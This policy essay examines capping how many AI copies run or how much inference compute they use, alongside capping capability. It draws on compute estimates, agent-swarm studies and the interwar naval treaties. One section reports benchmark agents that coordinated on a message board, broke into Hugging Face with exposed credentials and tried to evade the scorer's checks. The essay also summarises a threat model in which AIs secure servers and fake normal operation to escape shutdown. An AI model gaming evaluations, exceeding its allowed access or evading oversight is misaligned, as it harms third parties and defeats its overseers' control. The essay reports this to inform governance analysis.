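# Limiting how much AI is run, alongside limiting how capable it is

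## What a limit on AI capability leaves open

A capability cap restrains artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting how capable any single system may be. It might permit systems that match a skilled human at programming, research or planning and forbid anything better. A scale cap instead limits how much AI people run, whatever its ability.

A limit on how capable AI is doesn't limit how much of it is run, because training a model and running it are separate steps. A company first trains a model, which takes a great deal of computing over weeks or months and produces a very large file of numbers. The company can then load that file onto as many chips as it can buy or rent. Each running copy, or instance, works on its own tasks. Engineers call running a trained model "inference" and the computing it takes "inference compute." A capability cap restricts what the model in the file is able to do,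 but leaves open how many instances run, how fast they run, and how much of a society's work they do.

These questions hardly arise with a human expert, because there is only one of her and she works at human speed. The developer of a model exactly as capable as that expert could run a million copies of it the afternoon training finished, given enough chips.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky described the problem early, in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes titled *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed AIs of roughly human ability, able to do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer, whereas earlier writing on dangerous AI had focused on systems much smarter than people.

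Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training has enough computing to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that such a system arrives around 2036. On those figures, the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He treated this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might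 take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he called this prospect an AI "population explosion".

Karnofsky was writing about AIs that act together against humanity, but copies that obey their owner perfectly would give the owner the same advantage in numbers. A government that could put a hundred million competent AI engineers and analysts onto weapons design within a year would alarm its neighbours even if none of the engineers was a genius.

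He answered several objections. One was that people could switch off the servers. He thought a large population of AIs would probably find a way to secure servers out of people's reach, for instance by recruiting human allies or by faking normal operation on a company's own machines. This part is speculative, as he acknowledged. Another objection was that the AIs would have no bodies. He replied that we should also worry about a vast population of skilled humans on another planet who could attack only over the internet. A third was that if many companies and governments had AI, they might hold each other in check. He replied that this fails if the AIs coordinate across owners, but this reply works only for AIs that have escaped human control. If copies stay loyal to rival owners, the balance depends on how evenly the chips are divided among the owners.

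The number of copies is the least certain part of the argument. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates it by dividing the available computing power by the amount that one artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental skills) would need. If each AGI needs a lot, the world just after the first one looks almost exactly like the world before it. If each needs little, hundreds of millions may run at once. Even one hundred million, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

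Growth theory reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any conflict between humans and machines. In the usual account, the supply of labour limits how fast an economy can grow, because the population grows slowly and each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to work it. If machines can do everything a worker does, the economy can manufacture labour. It can spend its output on chips, use them to run more AI workers, and produce more output, so the size of the human population no longer sets the limit. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that nobody can double the human population every year, whereas AI companies have been doubling their chips. None of this requires superhuman ability. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, told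 Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expect explosive growth even though they doubt there will be an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway process in which AIs design ever better AIs. The argument does require machines to substitute fully for workers, because any necessary tasks that still need people would hold back the rest.

### Three things a scale cap can count

A cap on scale can limit the number of instances, the amount of inference compute, or the share of work that AI does. The choice matters because a developer can hold one of these steady while another rises.

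Counting instances is the most intuitive way to measure how much AI is run, but a developer can trade copies for speed on the same chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked through an example for the scenario *AI 2027*, using a model with ten trillion parameters and 1,000 units of a large inference chip that he expected to exist by 2027. The chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or about 20 million tokens a second in total. A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. If each instance of the model is instead spread over ten chips and serves only ten streams at a time, the same chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, or about 1.35 million in total. A rule that cut the number of copies by a factor of 440 could therefore cut output by a factor of only about 15, and each remaining copy would run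 thirty times faster than before. The developer might prefer this arrangement for work that has to be done one step after another, such as a single chain of research.

A limit on total inference compute avoids this problem, since fast and slow copies both use up the allowance. The limit can count arithmetic operations (FLOP) or the chips that perform them. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. A compute limit has two weaknesses: the same compute does more work as software improves, and the boundary between running a model and training one is unclear. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about a fifth of its computing in 2024 to have models write training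 data for other models, and he expected a leading company to have AIs do more and more of its research. Both activities involve a trained model producing tokens, so a rule on inference has to specify whether they count.

The third kind, a work-share limit, caps the fraction of some body of work that AI may do, such as a firm's programming or an army's targeting decisions. It comes closest to what people tend to worry about and needs no knowledge of chips, but it does need a unit of work, and the available statistics measure only related things. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*, August 2026). That is a share of workers, and the share of work done by AI could be tiny or large. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports, as of October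 2026, that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own), valued at list prices, has lately doubled about every month. Spending can double without the share of work doubling, but with growth that fast, a ceiling reviewed once a year would be badly out of date.

### From computing to workers

Comparing any of these limits with a human workforce requires converting computing into an equivalent number of workers, and the core formula for this is a single division. The usual unit is the digital worker, the amount of AI activity that does as much as one human worker in a day on tasks the AI can do.

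$$\text{digital workers} = \frac{\text{tokens produced per day}}{\text{tokens needed for one human workday}}$$

Denain and colleagues estimated the fraction for OpenAI in October 2025, when GPT-5 was the company's main model. They estimated the numerator in two ways.

The first estimate starts from hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second, so at peak they could perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a day. Chips that serve live users run far below their peak. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 percent, which reduces the total to around $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so each token requires 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily total by the FLOP per token gives somewhere between 10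 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second method starts from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two methods has a median of 19 trillion.

The bottom of the fraction is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many tokens a person gets through in a day. People think far more than they write, so Denain and colleagues began with the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute. That makes 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by this figure gives about 80 million workers. But this treats a token of GPT-5's output as worth one token of human thought. The alternative is to count the tokens GPT-5 uses to complete whole tasks. METR, an organisation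 that measures what AI systems can do, has a set of mostly software tasks with known human completion times, and GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output is equivalent to that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range. The figure appears as "tens of millions" in the article's summary line and as 7 million in its text, which suggests how rough the estimate is.

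An older method gives a much smaller answer. It divides the available computing by the computing of a human brain, which a common estimate puts at $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. A brain would use nearly $10^{20}$ FLOP in 24 hours, and $10^{25}$ divided by that is about 100,000 workers. (Epoch's article describes the gap between the methods as 500-fold, but the two numbers it prints are about 70-fold apart.) The median of 7 million implies that GPT-5 uses about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to do a day's work on a task it can manage, roughly a sixtieth of what a brain would use in a day. The methods differ because the brain method in effect counts everything a brain does, including seeing, walking and sleeping, while the token method counts only the text that the job took. Both inputs are uncertain. If AI that could handle the whole range of human work needed much larger models, or far more tokens per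 task, the true count would be closer to the brain method's figure.

Denain and colleagues were explicit that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people. Their estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and there were many that GPT-5 could not do at any price. But a cap at human level would still let developers add the missing skills, and as they did, each "worker" in the estimate would come closer to doing a person's whole job, on the same hardware. Employers would also have a financial reason to use AI, since an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer would have cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5, where GPT-5 could do it.

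There is at least one separate count, though it deserves only light weight. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the revenue of AI providers, about $90 billion a year, would pay for 6.8 million full-time AI workers. This is close to Epoch's 7 million only by coincidence, because the blog's figure is for the whole world and Epoch's is for OpenAI alone. The agreement on tokens per worker is more useful. The blog assumes 57.6 million output tokens a month for each worker, or about 2.9 million per working day, which is within the range from METR's tasks.

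### How fast the number grows

Seven million workers would be over three times the staff of the world's largest employer but still a small part of the world economy. Denain and colleagues judged that number too small to drive explosive growth, even if the AI could fully replace a human. It might be enough if the workers were concentrated in AI research, since the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees combined. The case for a scale cap depends more on how fast the number increases.

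Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips can produce if the model and the length of requests stay the same. A chip can run a language model only as fast as it can calculate and move data in and out of memory. The combined calculation speed of the world's chips is growing 3.4-fold a year, and their combined memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower-growing total sets the limit in the long run, so inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. Efficiency gains, which this figure leaves out, would add to it.

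Suppose, as an illustration, that OpenAI's 7 million digital workers multiplied at that rate. There would be 24 million after one year, 81 million after two, 275 million after three, 935 million after four and about 3.2 billion after five, which is near the size of the world's workforce. The starting number is very uncertain, but changing it shifts the date by only a few years. If the true number in 2025 was 400,000, the total would reach 3.2 billion a little over two years later, and if it was 300 million, about three years earlier. The result is more sensitive to the growth rate. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, and at that rate 7 million would become only about 400 million in five years.

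One can also apply the formula directly to the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up some 40 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that scores close to where GPT-5 did in August 2025. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, which is typical of coding agents, the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second, or about 520 trillion a day. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million a second, or about 43 trillion a day. If Kimi needs about as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, the chips could support 65 to 650 million digital workers in the first case and 5 to 54 million in the second, provided they did nothing else. This calculation uses Epoch's numbers, but Epoch did not publish it. Epoch has since reached a similar conclusion, writing in the subtitle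 of an October 2, 2026, article that the buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers.

Epoch AI's researchers have given reasons both for and against expecting the growth to last five years. *AI in 2030* finds that present trends in computing could feasibly continue to the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the factors most likely to interrupt them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that spending on AI chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, was not guaranteed to keep rising so quickly after 2026. Weak demand seems less likely to slow the growth for now, since Epoch's rough indicators show the world's use of tokens growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply.

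All of these figures describe capacity, and ten times as many copies won't necessarily get ten times as much done. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents add speed more than intelligence.

### Who runs the computing

How far this shifts power between companies or countries depends on who has the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the latest estimates of how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

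| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's total had risen about 17-fold in two years. The company used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for inference. By the same arithmetic as before, half of 1.74 million would run about 13 million digital workers instead of 7 million, though some of that increase may come from a change in how Epoch made the estimate.

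The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world's operational stock at 12 to 16 million at the time, depending on how long new chips take to install, and concluded that the five together probably used less than half of it. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the stock. No single developer was close to being able to outnumber all the others. This lends some support to the balance-of-power objection that Karnofsky dismissed, at least while people remain in charge of their AIs.

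A scale cap on the five best-known developers would also have left more than half of the world's AI computing uncapped. Much of that computing runs recommendation systems for social media and advertising, or serves smaller AI companies and cloud customers. Some of it runs open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to copy. One of these models, Kimi K2.6, is about as capable as GPT-5, and anyone with enough chips can put many copies of it to work.

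A limit on chip owners would have covered more computing than one on AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use, and according to Epoch AI, five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's total. The gap in coverage may close, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the world. In Epoch's illustration, if the two start with 20 percent of the total and their computing grows a third faster than the total, they reach about 80 percent within five years.

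## What more copies of the same model can add

A cap on the number of copies is useful only if extra copies make a difference when ability stays the same. Extra copies might get through more separate tasks, finish one task sooner, or solve a problem that a single copy would never solve. The first is the easy case, since a thousand copies can translate a thousand unrelated contracts in the time one copy takes to translate one. The argument from growth theory depends on little more than that, because much of an economy's work consists of separate jobs. Weapons design and AI research are harder cases, because many copies would work on the same few problems and could get in each other's way.

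### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But many had impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, some found they could leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI, counts about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked.

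The decisive discoveries came from individual agents. One found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and, a day later, a first way into the company's systems. Another got much deeper access that afternoon. A single agent could in principle have done any of this, but success was far more likely with hundreds searching. If each agent had, say, a 0.2 percent chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 18 percent with 100 agents and 91 percent with 1,200. The real advantage was probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to try the same things.

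The board also spread each discovery quickly. When a second agent reproduced the first way in and posted it, hundreds of others dropped their own projects and joined. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, some only briefly.

Having many agents also made each one expendable. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. METR concluded that a lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, and that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. This is the best evidence from the incident that a group can do things a single copy can't.

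METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found the general-purpose cheat they were working towards. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer reached in the wrong way, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it, and the answers that the agents worked out within hours of setting up the board would have passed.

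A limit on instances would have had to be very strict to prevent all this. Within a few hours of the board's first message, over 50 agents had sent more than a thousand messages on it. A limit of a hundred agents would probably have made the attack slower and less likely to succeed, but it might not have stopped a board from forming.

### Finishing the same task sooner

Anthropic measured the effect of the number of agents more directly in the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. When all groups had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain, and adding more helped much less. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, also reports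 that its swarm of Kimi K2.5 agents cut waiting time 4.5-fold, according to *The swarm that designs itself*, a blog post by the vendor Doubleword.

The most famous swarm so far is OpenAI's. In September 2026 the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a long-open question about the equations of fluid flow. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* gives OpenAI's figures of 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens, which works out at 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second. A single copy would have needed a century to produce as much text at that speed, or three years at 1,350 tokens a second, the fast setting in Dean's example.

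Much of that text may have been unnecessary. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said in interviews that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't checked because running thousands of agents is expensive. He gave less than a tenth of the credit to the multi-agent approach and most of the rest to the underlying model. Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that one instance would eventually have reached the same result on its own.

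How much time a group saves depends on whether the task can be split up. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that a centrally coordinated team scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, teams did 70 percent worse than one agent.

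Economists summarise this with a single exponent, λ, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter. If $N$ agents work on a task together,

$$\text{speed} \propto N^{\lambda}$$

A task that divides perfectly has λ = 1. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which is close to the usual estimates for teams of people. At those values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one but use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours. A rule that cut the number of agents tenfold would make the work take three to five times as long.

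If a policy aims to slow things down, this effect on speed is already a reason to care how many copies run. Extra speed can also lead to more capable models later. If many copies run experiments on how to improve AI, the copies themselves don't improve, but the next model arrives sooner and is better. Brown thought a threefold speed-up of AI research was possible but did not expect a hundredfold one any time soon.

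### Do more agents solve harder problems?

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that adding more agents helps little on hard problems. He compares several ways output might grow with the number of agents. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 helps no more than going from one to ten. In some multi-agent results, the gains level off even faster. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse.

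His main target is the prediction of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, models a loop in which AIs doing research make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. In their illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume a larger effect, in which doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

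A little arithmetic shows why the curve matters so much. Suppose that the chips stay fixed and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Research then speeds up by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. Ideas also get harder to find, so suppose that each doubling takes a fraction $g$ more research than the one before. The next doubling arrives sooner than the last only if

$$2^{\lambda} > 1 + g$$

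With λ = 1, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. With λ = 0.5, each must take less than 41 percent more. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same fixed amount of research, but the amount needed for the next doubling grows by a percentage each time, so progress eventually slows however small $g$ is.

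Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. Fitting a power law to those two numbers gives an exponent of about 0.1. That probably understates what extra agents can do, because experiments need chips and human attention as well as tokens. When many agents work together on a large project, the quality has been uneven. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. In the company's own account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the result a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

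The most direct of several replies to Naam is a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing, and there was one task that only a team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress, and AI research often involves such tasks. But the paper covers only a few tasks, and nobody yet knows how far the result generalises.

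Another reply is that the measured curves may reflect poor training for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts and predicted that this wouldn't last. Brown says OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Curves measured on those models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones, although the gains also flattened in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5.

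Running more copies can also make work more reliable, which matters on tasks that are hard mainly because they are long. If a model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it has about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake and practically no chance of completing a million. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a company lab's account of its own system, describes a way round this. The system divides a task into single steps, gives each step to several small agents, and accepts the first answer that leads every other by a set number of votes. The lab reports that the system completed over a million steps with no errors. If there are two possible answers and the agents err independently and are right 99 percent of the time, requiring a four-vote lead reduces errors to about one in 100 million steps. The method needs a task that someone can divide into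 easy steps. Because one instance could cast all the votes in turn, a cap on instances would slow such a system without making it less reliable.

The wider argument about an intelligence explosion remains open. Eth and Davidson conclude that the loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automated research will probably produce explosive progress, but that the usual forecasts leave out how quickly technology improves our ability to use large amounts of research effort at once. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a METR report's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The report relies partly on unpublished data, and better models could explain the acceleration just as well as more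 copies could.

Present evidence seems to favor Naam's case, at least once more than about ten agents are working on one hard problem. That weakens one reason for capping the number of copies, the fear that having enough AI researchers would by itself set off an intelligence explosion. More copies can still speed up work and increase the volume of separate work.

### When a larger group does worse

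Adding agents can even make a group's answer worse. In *Flag Game*, a study from NTT Research and Harvard, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and asked which country it belonged to. The agents, all copies of OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, then exchanged guesses in pairs and could revise their answers. Average accuracy after these exchanges was highest in groups of 16 and declined in larger ones.

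Small groups tended to fail by agreeing on a wrong country, while large groups tended to split. In one run with the French flag, a group of four agents lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical bands.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern with a simple model. An agent's piece of the flag settles the matter for the true country with probability $a_T$, points firmly to a wrong one with probability $a_R$, and is otherwise ambiguous. Agents with clear evidence keep their answer, while the rest tend to copy what they hear. In a group of $N$ agents, the probability that nobody has clear evidence for the truth, and the probability that nobody has clear evidence for the rival, are

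$$(1-a_T)^N \quad\text{and}\quad (1-a_R)^N$$

In one of their calculations, $a_T$ is about 0.29 and $a_R$ about 0.16. The chance that at least one agent has clear evidence for the truth is then 75 percent in a group of four and 99.6 percent in a group of 16. But the chance that at least one has clear evidence for the wrong country also rises, from 50 percent to 94 percent, and in a group of 64 it is almost 100 percent. Large groups therefore nearly always contain both camps, and neither can persuade the other. Outside corrections also do less in large groups. When the experimenters gave an eighth of the agents a better piece of the flag, accuracy improved by 40 percent in groups of eight but by only about 17 percent in groups of 128.

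The experiment does not establish 16 as the largest useful size for a group of agents. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from a toy model. The result also depends heavily on how the agents communicate. In a version where every agent saw all the others' answers, changing only the instructions on how to weigh those answers raised accuracy from 54 to 81 percent. Earlier work they cite found that accuracy can keep rising as more agents are added if the agents vote without talking. Their experiment is most useful for understanding how a false belief takes hold in a group, and they give the Hugging Face agents' mistaken theory of the scorer as a real example.

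### Fewer copies that think longer

So far the question has been what happens when a developer adds computing and uses it to run more copies. A developer with a fixed supply of chips has another choice, because the same chips can handle many tasks with little thought each or a few tasks with a great deal:

$$\text{total inference compute} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{compute per task}$$

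Ord (2025) works out the consequences in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). If a developer reaches a new level of ability by having a model do 100 times as much computing on each task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks as they could with an equally able model that reached that level through training. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies would shrink in proportion. The first human-level systems might even cost more to run than people cost to employ, which would delay their effect on the economy.

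Letting a model think for longer can greatly improve its performance. Ord cites a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that using ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times more compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases. They are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. The estimate predates OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that made long reasoning before an answer a standard technique, so the ratio may have changed since.

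A group of copies often does not do much better than one copy using the same amount of computing. If it did, a cap on instances would still limit what a developer could do with its chips. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a preprint from Stanford, compares one agent with teams given the same budget of thinking tokens. The researchers tested four models and five kinds of team on two sets of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The single agent was almost always the best or tied for best, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

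The preprint offers a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that team members pass on. The messages come from $C$, so they can lose information about the answer but can't add any:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that used its whole context perfectly could write the team's messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done. But real models lose track of details in long texts, and structured teams did better than the single agent when the researchers badly corrupted the input. Teams also helped weaker models more. The theorem also assumes that one agent can hold all the relevant information, whereas in the Hugging Face incident hundreds of agents were gathering it separately.

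A developer under a cap on instances could therefore recover much of what it lost by making each remaining copy better. In Dean's example, fewer copies run thirty times faster on the same chips, so each could do thirty times as much thinking before the same deadline. On the 2023 exchange rate, that is worth about 5 to 30 times more pre-training compute. Ord cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so the copies would gain the equivalent of one to two years of growth at that pace. This estimate is generous because the gains level off and a model that already thinks at length has less to gain. But the developer could also run a larger model on the same chips, or have each instance draft many answers in parallel and keep the best, unless the rule counted every draft as an instance.

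A related weakness of capability caps is that a model's ability can depend on how long it thinks. A model that matches a human expert after a minute of thought might surpass her after a day, so a cap on ability has to specify how much computing the model may use during testing. Rules based on training compute don't account for this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations of training, regardless of how long the finished model thinks about each question.

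A limit on total inference compute is harder to get round in this way, because a developer that has its models think for longer can then run fewer tasks. The limit therefore restrains ability as well as the number of copies. If it also covers the computing that AI developers use for experiments, it slows the arrival of better models, and Eth and Davidson list a fixed supply of computing for experiments among the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A developer could still concentrate its allowance on a few very hard problems. The 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof were less than 1 percent of what OpenAI produced on an average day in October 2025, by the central estimate of Denain and colleagues. Even if the unreleased model needs ten times as much computing per token as GPT-5 did, a company with half of OpenAI's 2025 computing could have done several such runs a week.

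## The naval treaties, which limited both the power and the number of warships

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers tried to limit both how powerful a warship could be and how much of each kind a navy could have. They applied both limits to battleships from the start. For the first eight years, they limited only the power of each individual cruiser, a smaller and faster kind of ship, and not how much cruiser capacity a navy could have. The treaties are therefore a rough test of limiting the power of ships with and without also limiting their quantity.

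### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

Britain, the United States and Japan all had large warship-building programmes when US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington in November 1921. He proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. He offered to give up 30 American ships (846,000 tons), half of them still under construction, if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). In the end the United States gave up 771,000 tons.

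Under the treaty that followed, a new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches in calibre. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships once replacements came in, at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Together the limits allowed Britain and the United States 15 ships each of the largest size, and Japan nine. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep for the time being. It makes a few exceptions, such as Britain's 41,200-ton Hood. The treaty also began a ten-year pause in building capital ships, though Britain could build two during that time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) counts the pause among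 the benefits of naval arms control.

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Designers soon treated the maximum as the standard size. In September 1925 a New Zealand newspaper (archived in Papers Past) reported that all the leading powers were concentrating on the fastest and most heavily armed ships possible within 10,000 tons. It predicted a new race to build cruisers instead of battleships. Britain was already building five Kent-type cruisers at about £3 million each. The same year the head of the US Navy asked for 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, partly to compensate for the treaty's ban on fortifying US bases in the western Pacific.

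The three largest navies met in Geneva in June 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships, but gave up in August. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers and limit the size of each, and according to the historian Szudarek, its plan divided cruisers into heavy and light. The Americans wanted to apply the battleship ratio to smaller ships, which would have given them as much cruiser tonnage as Britain. *The First London Naval Conference, 1927–1930* (2024) puts much of the blame on poor preparation and the influence of naval officers in the American delegation. But the two sides also wanted different things from a cruiser fleet, so a rule that suited one would have hurt the other.

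### The 1930 compromise and the end of the system

The three powers finally limited cruiser numbers in London in 1930. They divided cruisers by gun size and gave each navy a separate total for each kind. This table compares the main limits, with totals in the order United States, Britain, Japan.

| Ships | Limit on each ship | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000; 525,000; 315,000 tons |
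| Cruisers, 1922 | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | none |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 180,000; 146,800; 108,400 tons (18, 15 and 12 ships) |
| Light cruisers, 1930 | 10,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns | 143,500; 192,200; 100,450 tons |

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) let the United States trade power for quantity at a fixed rate. It could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers, of about 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. If it gave up all three, its cruisers would total 339,000 tons, the same as the British figure.

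The new limits still had gaps. The treaty defined a light cruiser by its guns, so a navy could build one as large as a heavy cruiser. The cruiser totals applied to three powers, but not to France or Italy. If France or Italy built enough to worry one of the three, that power could raise its own limits, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

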